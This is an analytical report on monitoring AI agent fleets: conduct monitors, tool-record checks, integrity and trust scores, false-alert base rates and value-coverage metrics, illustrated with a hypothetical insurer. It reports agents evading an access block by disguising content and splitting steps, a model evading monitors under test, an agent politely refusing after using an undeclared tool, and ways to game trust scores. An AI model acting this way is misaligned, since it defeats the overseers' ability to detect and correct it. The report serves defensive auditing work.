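Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, an open-source project that tests an agent by sending it questions based on its declared skills. For an agent that declares only that it looks up current weather, AgentTrust writes three kinds of questions: some within the skill ("What's the weather in Paris?"), some far outside it (a request to schedule a meeting), and some near misses (how much snow Boston got last winter).

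In AgentTrust, a language model rates each answer from 0 to 1 for compliance. AgentTrust also checks the record of the agent's tool calls. It learns what is normal from the tools the agent uses on questions within its skill, and a language model then judges whether each of those tools fits a declared skill.

The tool record can lower the score for the text. If the weather agent calls its weather tool while answering a question about hiking trails, AgentTrust halves the score, so a 0.8 becomes 0.4. A single call to a tool that fits none of the agent's declared skills reduces both the score for that answer and the agent's overall score to zero. An answer also scores zero if the agent should have used a tool but relied instead on what its model already knew, for example by describing Tokyo's usual climate when asked for today's weather. AgentTrust excludes failed tool calls because they reflect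 the reliability of the service behind the tool, not the agent's behaviour.

Red Hat says the hardest case to detect is an agent that politely refuses a request after calling an undeclared tool. The refusal alone would earn a high score, which is a good reason to check tool records as well as text. The same applies to the insurer, where a customer agent could open someone else's file and then tell the caller that it cannot discuss that person's claim.

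Red Hat reports that violations cluster around the near misses but publishes no figures. It also lists several limitations. The current version tests only single questions and answers, after the fact. An agent with dozens of tools may not use all its legitimate ones during the test, so the test would give an incomplete picture of normal behaviour. And the language model that rates the answers may have the same weaknesses as the agent.

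### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported that OpenAI had published results in March 2026 from a conduct monitor in daily use. Misconduct by the company's internal coding agents is especially worrying because they can reach some of its systems and read the code behind its safeguards. The monitor, based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, looks for behaviour that conflicts with a user's intent or the company's security rules. It reads the whole session, including the agent's written reasoning and tool calls, and assigns any problem a category and a severity.

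The monitor finishes its review within 30 minutes of the end of a session. People see only the sessions it flags as suspicious, which OpenAI says also limits the intrusion on employees' privacy. A 30-minute delay is short for an investigation but far too long to stop an action, and OpenAI says it would like to shorten the delay and eventually check actions before they take effect.

Over five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 produced alerts of moderate severity, many because staff had provoked bad behaviour to test the system. No real session produced an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues hidden aims of its own.

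In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and split its work into small steps so that no single step looked wrong, before settling on a permitted approach. A monitor that judged each action separately could easily have missed this. The monitor in this case was useful because it led OpenAI to conclude that its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour and to rewrite them. Similar incidents then became rarer but did not stop.

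OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses on real traffic, since nobody knows how many violations the traffic contained. The monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately, but employees are likely to report the most noticeable ones. It also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI says that test was easier than real use in several respects.

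The monitor could not cover less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from custom or local setups. For 20 million sessions, 0.1% would be 20,000, twenty times the number of moderate alerts. The five-month period also ended before July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the absence of top-level alerts is not evidence about later models or other kinds of work.

### When the monitor shares the agent's faults

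OpenAI used one of its own models to monitor agents built on its models. A model willing to scheme might also be willing to cover for a copy of itself. When a reader raised this in an online discussion, a researcher who worked on the monitor agreed that it was a concern but argued that the most capable models are still the best main monitors for now. Part of the researcher's reasoning was that the misbehaviour OpenAI mostly sees is an obsession with completing the task. OpenAI also has several monitors, including older models, review every session.

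Using several monitors helps if they make different mistakes. Older models from the same company may have been trained on similar data with similar methods, so they are probably less independent than a model from another developer or a simple rule that blocks a forbidden action.

A monitor can also be too lenient without scheming. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models judge their own work more kindly. They changed only how the action was presented. In one condition, the model saw it in a new conversation, as material from a user. In others, the model saw it as something it had just done.

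The models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one test, they were about five times more likely to approve a code change that followed an attacker's planted instructions when the change appeared to be their own. Another test measured how well a model's ratings separated working code from faulty code, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. The score was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated its own earlier code in a later reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and 0 when the leak appeared to be its own.

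The bias depended on where the action appeared in the conversation. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect alone, and giving it more room to reason did not consistently help. The bias was strongest when the model really had produced the action. Developers who test a monitor on a fixed set of examples written by others may therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own work.

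An operator can remedy this easily. The insurer should send the record to a monitor in a new conversation, rather than ask customer-112 at the end of the original one whether it followed the rules. Mnemom's protocol does roughly this by giving the agent's reasoning to a separate model in a fresh prompt. A fresh prompt does not help, though, if the monitor and the agent both fail to recognise the same violation.

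### How much written reasoning reveals

Mnemom's check on reasoning and OpenAI's monitor both depend on agents writing down what they are really doing. In the online discussion, the OpenAI researcher expected that, at least in the near term, monitors would catch a model planning to evade them, because models seemed to have little control over their written reasoning.

That expectation is now less secure. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

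These results come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to hide its behaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions, and that it has found no sign of hidden messages in the model's reasoning. The findings therefore do not show that Astra conceals misconduct in ordinary use, but they do make a clean reasoning record weaker evidence of good conduct than it was for the previous model. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning, and it has extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools.

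Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's architecture alarmed several safety researchers, mainly because other companies might extend the technique until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

An insurer that rents its models has no control over any of this, and a change of model could suddenly weaken its monitor. Records of actions are less vulnerable because a transfer appears on the bank's list whatever the agent wrote before making it.

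### Why most alerts may be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose 10 of the insurer's 100,000 actions in a day are real violations, and the monitor catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable actions. On average, it would correctly flag 9 violations and wrongly flag about 1,000 acceptable actions that day.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
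|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Acceptable actions | About 1,000 | About 98,990 | 99,990 |

The insurer receives about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 (0.9%) are real. If staff spend five minutes on each alert, they need 84 hours to review one day's alerts.

The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = (v × c) ÷ (v × c + (1 − v) × f)

Here v is the share of actions that are violations, c is the share of violations the monitor catches, and f is the share of acceptable actions it wrongly flags. Because v is only 0.0001 for the insurer, even a small f produces far more false alerts than real ones.

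A monitor's accuracy in a test can be misleading if failures are rarer in deployment. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports on a detector tested on runs of which 87% had failed. Between 97% and 99% of its alerts were correct. But at a setting where the detector catches 63% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good runs, only 25% of its alerts would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed.

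The 1% false-alarm rate in the insurer's example may be optimistic. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tested a language model that judged agents' steps one at a time. The model caught 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe runs. With three steps of context, it caught 57.9% of violations but wrongly flagged 47.1% of safe runs. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) asked three recent models to decide which of an agent's decisions a user should hear about. They flagged between 12% and 88% of the cases that did not warrant it, depending on the model and the setting. Each rate is based on only 50 cases, and the task is slightly different from finding violations.

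Large companies' monitors raise far fewer alerts. Anthropic's first monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, and OpenAI's produced at most one moderate alert per 20,000 sessions. False alarms are only some of these alerts at most, so the false-alarm rates must also be far below 1%. An operator can achieve this by setting a stricter threshold for alerts, but the monitor will then usually miss more violations.

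A second check on flagged actions can help more. If the insurer passes its 1,009 alerts to another monitor with the same accuracy, about 8 real violations and 10 false alarms remain, so nearly half the alerts are real. However, the two monitors together miss about two violations instead of one. These figures assume that the monitors make independent mistakes. If both are versions of the same model, the second may repeat many of the first one's errors, leaving staff a much longer list of alerts to review.

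Exact rules avoid much of the false-alert problem. For half of the alerts from a single check to be real, the insurer's monitor could wrongly flag only about one acceptable action in 11,000. A program that compares a payment with a £5,000 limit can achieve that rate if the recorded amount is correct, but a model that interprets "fair treatment" is unlikely to. The insurer should therefore turn as much of the card as it can into exact limits and use a model to judge the remaining values.

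## The integrity score and what it can show

An integrity score turns many verdicts into a single number. The simplest version is a division:

integrity score = clear verdicts ÷ checks analysed

In the insurer's table, the monitor cleared 498 of customer-112's 500 actions, which gives a score of 0.996. The score does not show what the other two actions were. Sending a claim file to a stranger and forgetting to mention the complaints procedure each lower it by 0.002.

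The integrity score depends on how the operator treats doubtful cases. Suppose the monitor returns 490 verdicts of "clear", nine of "review needed" and one of "boundary violation". The agent scores 98.0% if only "clear" verdicts count as passes, and 99.8% if "review needed" verdicts count as passes too.

### Composite scores and their weights

Vendors often combine the share of clear verdicts with other measures. Garden lists five components of Mnemom's trust score and their weights, but does not define the components exactly:

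| Component | Weight | What it appears to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity ratio | 40% | The share of checks that came back clear |
| Compliance | 20% | Past violations, with older ones counting exponentially less |
| Drift stability | 20% | How steady the agent's behaviour has been |
| Trace completeness | 10% | How much of the agent's activity its traces record |
| Coherence compatibility | 10% | How well its values fit those of other agents |

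In *Building Trust Infrastructure for the Agentic Economy*, Garden puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and compares it to a credit rating. Garden gives CCC as Mnemom's lowest letter grade, but the data format that Glama reproduces goes down to D and adds NR, presumably for unrated agents.

If the components combine as a plain weighted sum, an agent that fails one check in five but is perfect on everything else scores 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 = 0.92, or 920 out of 1,000. Its compliance component would probably fall too, but high values on the other three components could still hide much of the problem.

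Microsoft (2026) announced its Agent Governance Toolkit in April. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* gives a formula with four components, each running from 0 to 1,000:

trust score = 0.35 × compliance + 0.25 × task success + 0.25 × behaviour + 0.15 × identity

Each policy violation takes 50 points off compliance, which lowers the total score by 17.5 points regardless of what the agent did. Twenty violations reduce compliance to zero, but an agent that is perfect on the other three components still scores 650, above the 600 that the guide's moderate settings require for sending email.

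Hood (2026) warns about this weakness in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, a draft standard for exchanging such scores. In a linear average, a high value on one component can offset a low value on any other. Hood recommends letting a low value on an essential component dominate the total. For the insurer, a payment agent with a poor compliance record could then get a poor score however many tasks it completes.

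Other documentation for Microsoft's toolkit gives different formulas. Microsoft's tutorial *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring* uses five components, with policy compliance and security weighted at 25% each, output quality at 20%, and resource efficiency and collaboration at 15% each. The toolkit's Rust code, in docs.rs' *agentmesh 3.7.0*, lists the same five components. Another Microsoft tutorial has four components, with weights totaling only 85%. Microsoft describes the TypeScript version's scoring as Bayesian. Yet Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* requires every version to conform to one specification.

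Because of these differences, an agent with 450 points is "standard" in the advanced tutorial but "probationary", with read-only access, in the calibration guide. Operators should therefore check what their installed version calculates.

None of these documents gives evidence that its weights are right. A credit rating agency can compare its grades with later defaults. The equivalent test for Mnemom would check whether agents rated AAA commit fewer violations in the following month than agents rated CCC, with violations judged independently of the monitor that produced the ratings. Garden reports no such test, and Microsoft's guides give no data behind their weights or penalties. Microsoft nevertheless claims in its self-assessment that the score "quantifies agent trustworthiness".

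Pelto (2026) is more cautious in *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, an internet-draft with an expiry date of 6 October 2026. An internet-draft is a working paper that anyone may submit to the internet's main standards body. The draft requires anyone who uses the protocol without a tested baseline to disclose a "calibration gap", to present the scores as indicators of risk, and not to shut an agent out on the score alone. The same requirements would suit the other scores.

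### How a score moves when conduct does not

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a day but writes too little reasoning on 200 of them for the monitor to judge. The monitor analyses the other 300 and clears 297. The operator could report any of three scores:

| Treatment of the 200 unjudged actions | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 297 ÷ 300 | 99.0% |
| Count them as clear | 497 ÷ 500 | 99.4% |
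| Count only actions shown to be clear | 297 ÷ 500 | 59.4% |

According to Glama, Mnemom's score covers only the checks labeled "analyzed" and excludes those labeled synthetic, quarantined or short of reasoning. Excluding synthetic checks makes sense, because they are planted test cases and not the agent's ordinary work. Excluding actions with little reasoning is riskier, because an agent that writes less gives the monitor less to flag. Mnemom publishes how many checks fall into each category, so readers can see when a high score covers only a small part of the record.

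Composite scores have the same problem when a whole component is missing. Hood's sample agent has 0.95 for provenance, 0.80 for attestation, 0.70 for behavioural history and 0.85 for compliance, but no value for its reputation among other agents. A plain average is 0.825 if the operator leaves out the missing value, 0.76 if they count it as a neutral 0.5, 0.66 if they count it as zero, and 0.86 if they count it as perfect. Hood records missing values as null and recommends that new agents start between 0.40 and 0.60, which at least avoids treating a lack of evidence as good conduct.

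Many scores drop missing values instead. Hashgraph Online's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score*, an open standard for scoring agents and models, divides by the total weight of the signals that are present. Collibra's *AI trust score*, part of its software for managing data and AI, gives zero weight to any factor an administrator disables. An operator using this kind of formula can raise an agent's score by switching off a measure on which the agent does badly.

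Some components have little to do with behavior. Collibra's score rises as a system advances through the stages of its lifecycle. In HCS-25, results from head-to-head contests between models count six times as much as checks on real outputs. In Microsoft's guide, an agent whose credentials expire loses 30 points even if its behavior hasn't changed.

The operator also decides how quickly a violation's effect on the score fades. Microsoft's advanced tutorial uses a moving average that gives the latest signal a weight of 10% and the previous value 90%. One violation lowers a perfect compliance value from 1.00 to 0.90, and 22 clean signals bring it back above 0.99. If an insurer's agent leaked a claim file, its compliance value would almost fully recover within half an hour at one action a minute. The calibration guide uses a period of at least seven days, or 3,500 actions for the same agent.

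The tutorial's software also records a positive signal for policy compliance whenever an agent completes a task. If an agent completes a task by emailing a claim file to the wrong person, its compliance value goes up unless a separate check reports the violation.

Time can lower a score as well. In Pelto's protocol, trust runs from 0 to 1 and decays between scans:

T(t) = T(t₀) × e^(−λ(t − t₀))

Here T(t₀) is the agent's trust at its last scan, t − t₀ is the number of seconds since then, and λ is the rate of decay. The default λ of 0.001 per second halves trust in about 11.6 minutes. An agent with full trust drops below 0.4, the quarantine threshold, in about 15 minutes. Missed scans bring further penalties.

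These rules can give the same agent very different scores. Claims-08 has been silent for 90 minutes, but the simple division still gives it a perfect score because all 410 of its checks were clear. Microsoft's calibration guide would also deduct nothing, since it penalises inactivity only after seven days. Pelto's formula would put the agent's trust below 0.01. That low score is useful if claims-08 is avoiding the gateway, but the formula would treat pay-03 the same way, even though the insurer itself paused that agent.

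A score can also be out of date. Mnemom recalculates its ratings every six hours, according to Glama. Hood recommends that a score be no more than 30 seconds old for a financial transaction and no more than 24 hours old for reading information. If one of the insurer's payment agents started misbehaving just after a recalculation, it could keep working under its old rating for nearly six hours.

### Combining 200 scores

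If the insurer's monitor wrongly flags 1% of acceptable actions, a faultless agent gets about five false alarms in 500 checks and scores about 0.990. Unless staff remove the false alarms first, it has only a 0.7% chance of finishing the day at 100%, as customer-017 did. If most of a fleet scores 100%, the monitor seldom flags anything, and the score cannot show whether the agents rarely act unacceptably or the monitor misses it when they do.

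Now suppose one payment agent falls to 0.80. The monitor has flagged 100 of its 500 actions, which is a serious failure for an agent that moves money. The fleet's mean barely changes:

(199 × 0.990 + 0.80) ÷ 200 = 0.9891

If the insurer pauses the agent and drops it from the average, the mean returns to 0.9900. Pausing the agent is sensible, but a manager who looks only at the mean would see a small dip and a full recovery, and would not learn that money may have gone to the wrong people.

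The mean also depends on the monitor. If the false-alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 1.1%, perhaps after an update, the mean would fall to 0.9890 even if no agent behaved differently. That drop is slightly larger than the one caused by the failing payment agent.

Other summaries catch different problems. The table assumes for simplicity that every faultless agent scores exactly 0.990:

| Situation | Mean | Minimum | 5th percentile | Share below 0.95 |
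|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 agents are faultless | 0.9900 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0% |
| One payment agent falls to 0.80 | 0.9891 | 0.800 | 0.990 | 0.5% |
| The insurer pauses and drops that agent | 0.9900 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0% |
| All 40 claims agents fall to 0.96 | 0.9840 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0% |

The minimum score can reveal a single failing agent, but it can also be low by chance. In a fleet of 200 faultless agents, the lowest-scoring one would have about 12 false alarms in a day and score about 0.976. A low percentile doesn't reveal one bad agent, but it falls when a whole group declines. The share of agents below a threshold shows how many need attention, but it misses the decline among the claims agents because none of them falls below the threshold.

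Microsoft's toolkit already reports the average, minimum and maximum, and can list the agents below a chosen threshold. The insurer should also report each kind of agent separately. When one of the ten payment agents drops to 0.80, their average falls from 0.990 to 0.971, about twenty times the change in the fleet's average. The insurer should also show a paused agent's last score beside the average instead of removing it without comment.

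### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose an agent has passed 1,000 checks without a violation. If its true violation rate is p and each action is independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^1,000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%. The record therefore rules out rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but is compatible with any lower rate.

A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at roughly 3 ÷ n after n checks without a violation. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the insurer needs about 30,000 checks without a violation, which takes one agent 60 days at 500 checks a day.

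The calculation assumes that the monitor catches every violation. If it catches 90%, the agent needs about 33,000 checks, or 67 days. *SafetyDrift* measured a catch rate of 52.6% for a language model judging single steps. At that rate, the agent needs about 57,000 checks, or 114 days. If 1% of checks raise a false alarm, 30,000 checks produce about 300 false alarms, and the record counts as free of violations only if someone reviews every alert and clears it. The count should start again whenever the agent's model, instructions or tools change, which may well happen within 60 days.

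Combining the ten payment agents' records is faster, because together they make 5,000 checks a day and reach 30,000 in six days. But the result then applies to their average. If nine never break a rule and the tenth does so once in 1,000 actions, the average is still 1 in 10,000. Agents that share a model may also fail together, so their records are not fully independent evidence.

The 75,000 daily checks on customer agents help even less with this question. They could rule out a high rate of violations among agents that answer customers, but those agents never make payments.

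### From a high score to a safe fleet

A manager who sees a score of 99% may conclude that the fleet is safe. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Nearly all the monitor's verdicts are clear.
2. A clear verdict means that the action was acceptable.
3. The actions that the monitor checks are representative of everything the agents do.
4. Efforts to raise the score have not weakened its connection to conduct.
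5. Agents that rarely break their rules do little harm.
6. Therefore the fleet is safe.

The score supports only the claim that the verdicts are clear. The operator needs separate evidence for the other premises.

Whether a clear verdict means an acceptable action depends on the monitor. With v, c and f again standing for the violation rate, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, the expected score is:

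score = 1 − v × c − (1 − v) × f

A monitor that flags 1% of actions at random gives a score of 0.99 no matter how badly the agents behave. Mnemom's proofs do not solve this problem. Its check on a rating confirms only that the rating comes from an unbroken chain of records, according to another directory page, getdrio's *Mnemom — Trust Ratings for AI Agents MCP server* (2026). Hood adds that a score based mainly on the issuer's own policies shows whether the issuer trusts the agent, not whether the agent deserves trust.

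An operator that has measured its monitor's errors with planted cases can partly correct for them, by rearranging the formula:

v = (1 − score − f) ÷ (c − f)

For the payment agent that scored 0.80, with c at 90% and f at 1%, this gives a violation rate of 21%, or about 107 of its 500 actions. The correction works well here because the agent committed so many violations. For an agent that scores 0.985, the estimate is 0.6% if the false-alarm rate is 1.0% and zero if it is really 1.5%, so a small error in f can determine whether the estimate shows any violations at all.

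The score may also be unrepresentative of an agent's riskier actions, even when the monitor checks every action. Suppose pay-07 takes 490 harmless steps, such as looking up claims, and makes ten payments, two of them to the wrong person. If the monitor catches both and raises no false alarms, pay-07 scores 99.6%, although a fifth of its payments were wrong. The insurer could solve this by scoring payments separately from lookups.

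Pelto describes two ways to exploit the same weakness. An agent can submit a stream of trivial text for scanning, which keeps its trust from decaying without revealing how it behaves on real work. It can also build up trust in a quiet setting where trust decays slowly, such as an archive, and then carry that trust into a busier one. Pelto's draft makes each scan require some computation and rejects repetitive text, but Pelto acknowledges that this does not fully prevent an agent from carrying trust into a new setting.

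Scores become less reliable once people have a reason to raise them. Mnemom lets owners display a badge and opt out of publishing a rating, so published ratings may look better than the full set. Hood warns that agents and issuers may manipulate the components, and recommends giving no weight to what an agent reports about itself. Microsoft's calibration guide limits increases to 50 points a day and stops agents from changing their own scores.

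Those limits do not apply to the people who write the rules. If the insurer's managers judged a team by its integrity score, the team could raise its score by adding "change bank details" to the actions its agents may take. The agents would behave as before, but the score would no longer count those changes as violations. An operator can discourage this by having someone outside the team approve changes to alignment cards and by recording the date of each change beside the score.

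Even a correct, representative and honest score would not show that the fleet does little harm. The payment agents take 5,000 actions a day, so at a true violation rate of 1 in 10,000 they would commit an average of one violation every two days. Each could be a missing note on a claim or a large transfer to a fraudster, and the simple score counts both equally. Giving severe violations more weight helps only after one has happened. Limits on what an agent can do, such as a cap on each payment, protect the insurer whatever the score.

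These objections defeat the conclusion that a high score makes a fleet safe. They do much less damage to two more modest uses.

Staff can use the score to decide which agents to review first. On the day that one payment agent scores 0.80 and the other 199 are faultless, the monitor raises about 1,095 alerts. If staff have time to review only 100, they will find about nine real violations by choosing alerts at random and about 96 by starting with the lowest-scoring agent.

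The score can also show change if the monitor and formula stay the same. According to getdrio, Mnemom gives its scoring method a version number that increases when the method changes, so an operator can avoid comparing scores from different versions. Small changes take time to establish. A faultless agent that normally has five false alarms a day will have ten or more on about 3% of days, so in a fleet of 200 such agents, roughly six will do so each day. One day at 0.980 is therefore weak evidence that something is wrong. A full week at 0.980 would mean about 70 alerts instead of 35, which chance alone would almost never produce, so the insurer should find out what changed.

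## Coverage of declared values

A value that nobody checks cannot lower an agent's integrity score, which is why claims-08 could score 100% with only two of its five values checked. Value coverage measures that gap. The insurer's table gives it agent by agent. For a whole fleet, the unit is the agent-value pair, meaning one agent together with one value on its card:

value coverage = agent-value pairs with a current, passed check ÷ all declared agent-value pairs

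This is a working definition, since neither a published standard nor Mnemom's protocol appears to supply a formula.

Two research papers calculate measures similar to coverage of declared values. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a certificate that shows what percentage of regulatory, performance and adversarial requirements an agent's passing tests cover. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) calculates the percentage of task requirements that a program can check. The second measure counts a requirement as soon as a check exists, so an agent that failed every check could still have 100% coverage, while it would have 0% by the first measure.

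*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* also labels a task "blocked" if there is nothing meaningful to observe. The same may be true of some declared values. An operator should mark these as blocked and keep them in the total, since leaving them out would raise coverage without anyone learning more about the agents.

### Declared, cited, tested, passed and held

People can easily confuse five claims about an agent and a value. For customer-112 and privacy, they are:

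| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The agent declares privacy | The word is on its card |
| The agent cites privacy | A trace lists privacy among the values applied |
| Someone has tested privacy | Staff put the agent in a situation where privacy matters and recorded what it did |
| The agent passed | Its conduct met a criterion that staff had set beforehand |
| The agent holds privacy as a value | It would also protect privacy in situations nobody has tested |

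Value coverage counts passed checks because declaring a value is much weaker evidence that an agent follows it. A card does not put values into a model's instructions, and even models instructed to follow values can violate them often. *Reflect* (2026) gave three models a set of principles with each request, and their answers still violated the principles 4–47% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Further reasoning about the principles reduced this to 2–13%.

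Asking an agent about its values is not a good test either. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared answers to a standard values questionnaire with choices in concrete scenarios and found only a modest match, in people as well as in models. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) gave web-browsing agents explicit values. The values changed the agents' decisions, but the agents remained highly sensitive to whatever the page made prominent. An agent that mentions privacy in its trace may therefore still click a large "Send file" button.

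It is much harder to show that an agent holds a value. Mnemom warns that its comparison of two agents' declared values does not verify that either agent holds them or will act on them.

### A driving test for values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, asked whether a short exam could settle the matter, much as a driving test does for drivers. In their setting, a person's values take the form of a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in. An agent is aligned to within a tolerance ε if, in every situation s:

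V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε

Here V*(s) is the highest long-run reward any agent could expect from situation s, and V(s) is what this agent can expect, both measured by the person's reward function. If ε is zero, the agent always does as well as possible by the person's standards.

The exam should use as few questions as possible while keeping two error rates below chosen limits: the chance that a misaligned agent passes and the chance that an aligned agent fails. The insurer could record the same quantities for each of its own checks. "Privacy: passed" means little unless the reader knows how much misconduct the check tolerates and how often a careless agent would pass it.

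Brown and colleagues prove that a short exam can verify exact alignment if the tester can query the agent's reward function or its preferences between courses of action. The proof assumes that the agent is rational, meaning it always picks the best action by its own reward function, and that the agent and the person describe the world with the same features. The rationality assumption matters because it lets the tester predict what the agent will do in situations outside the exam. If the tester can only ask which action the agent would take, exact verification is impossible.

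The insurer is in a worse position than this theory assumes. It can ask a language model about its preferences, but the answers may not match what the model does. No one at the insurer can write down a reward function for fair treatment, either. Staff can establish that an agent passed certain checks, but they can only infer from those checks whether it holds the value.

### Turning privacy into a check

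The word "privacy" on a card does not tell a tester what to look for. The insurer first has to choose a rule, the situations in which the rule matters, a criterion for passing, and a date when the result expires. It might make these choices for two of its values:

| | Privacy, for customer agents | Fair treatment, for claims agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Send a claim file only to the policyholder or someone the policyholder has authorised | Sort claims with the same relevant facts the same way, whoever made them |
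| Situations | Strangers, relatives and forged emails asking for a file; real policyholders asking for their own | Pairs of invented claims that differ only in the claimant's name |
| Pass criterion | No file sent in 300 improper requests, and at least 95% of proper requests met | No significant difference between groups over 1,000 pairs |
| Expiry | Any change of model, instructions or tools, or 90 days | The same, or any change to the sorting rules |

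The privacy check includes legitimate requests because an agent that refused everyone would otherwise pass. By the rule of three, 300 tests without a failure indicate a failure rate of at most about 1% in situations like those tested. The 90-day limit is a matter of judgement.

Staff have to stage these situations because many values seldom come up in ordinary traffic. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used Claude models to identify 3,307 values that Claude expressed in 308,210 conversations from one week. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and transparency in 17.4%, but three quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04% of them. If each action by one of the insurer's customer agents counted as a separate conversation, a value that rare would come up at most about once every five days for that agent.

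A staged situation can also fail to test anything, because the agent chooses its own path through a task and may miss the test. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a set of tests of agents' values, examined 1,200 runs in which the agent completed its task and found that a run covered, on average, about 89% of the planned opportunities to show a value. If customer-112 ends a call before the stranger asks for the file, staff should record no result rather than a pass.

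A test request should also avoid mentioning the value being tested. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier studies for using prompts that did so and for offering multiple-choice answers, which limits what those studies can show about open-ended dialogue. The insurer's fake caller, for example, should ask for the file without mentioning privacy.

To judge the result, staff need to know who received the file and whether the policyholder had consented. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that many agents do not record consent or changes of permission as separate events. When agents did record the relevant facts, an automatic check could detect 79.8% of policy violations. The paper recommends that developers design an agent's records together with the policies it must follow. For the insurer, this means adding fields for the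 caller's identity check and the policyholder's consent before testing begins.

Staff should also test the check itself, as they would the monitor, by feeding it the record of a known leak.

Finally, a pass becomes weaker evidence with time. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that agents tended to break their instructions more often as a task went on, especially when pressed with arguments that appealed to other values. It concludes that organisations cannot rely on initial compliance checks. Giving each pass a fixed expiry date deals only with changes between tests, so the insurer should also place some improper requests late in long conversations.

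Even a thorough check of this rule leaves much of privacy untested. An agent could protect every claim file and still ask customers for medical details it does not need. The fleet table should therefore name the part of the value that the insurer checked, such as "privacy: disclosure of claim files".

### Why one trace cannot verify fair treatment

A single trace can show that an agent sent a file to the wrong person, but usually not whether it treated someone fairly, because fairness depends on how the agent would have treated someone else with the same claim.

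Suppose the insurer sends its claims agents 1,000 pairs of invented claims. The two claims in each pair are identical except that the names suggest different ethnic groups. In 960 pairs, the agents sort both claims the same way. In the other 40, they send one claim for quick payment and the other for a fraud review, and 30 of the 40 claims sent for review have names that suggest the same ethnic group. If names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 450 such tests.

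Each of the 30 traces might still look fine, with a plausible reason for a fraud review and "fair treatment" among the values applied, so staff can see the problem only by comparing the pairs. The result applies to the claims agents as a group, because staff have too few pairs per agent to judge each one. If the group passes, the insurer can count fair treatment as covered for all 40 agents only while they share the same model, instructions and tools.

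### Calculating the insurer's coverage

Suppose the insurer moves the whole fleet to a new model. Every result in the earlier fleet table expires, and staff have time to repeat only some of the checks. They verify privacy and escalation for all 200 agents, and accuracy for the 150 customer agents. They do not recheck transparency or fair treatment.

| Group | Values covered per agent | Pairs covered | Pairs declared | Coverage |
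|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 customer agents | 3 of 5 | 450 | 750 | 60% |
| 40 claims agents | 2 of 5 | 80 | 200 | 40% |
| 10 payment agents | 2 of 5 | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| Whole fleet | | 550 | 1,000 | 55% |

The insurer could also report that 60% of its values have a check, since three of the five have been verified for at least some agents. It could report that 0% of its agents are fully verified, since none has passed on all five values. Or it could count each of its three configurations once, regardless of how many copies are running, and report 47%, since seven of the 15 configuration-value pairs have a passed check. All four figures are correct, so a coverage percentage needs to be labeled with what it counts.

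The configuration figure is often the least misleading. If staff tested one customer agent and applied the results to the other 149, the 450 covered pairs come from only three tests and should not be counted as 450 separate pieces of evidence.

Pair coverage is also a poor guide to what managers should check next. Checking accuracy for the ten payment agents would add ten pairs and raise coverage from 55% to 56%, while checking transparency for the customer agents would raise it to 70%. Yet the payment agents move money, and nobody has checked whether the new model pays the right amounts.

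There is an even easier way to raise the figure. Suppose the insurer deletes transparency and fair treatment from every card:

| Measure | With five declared values | With three declared values |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-value pairs covered | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 550 of 600 (92%) |
| Values with any passed check | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Agents fully verified | 0 of 200 (0%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
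| Configuration-value pairs covered | 7 of 15 (47%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |

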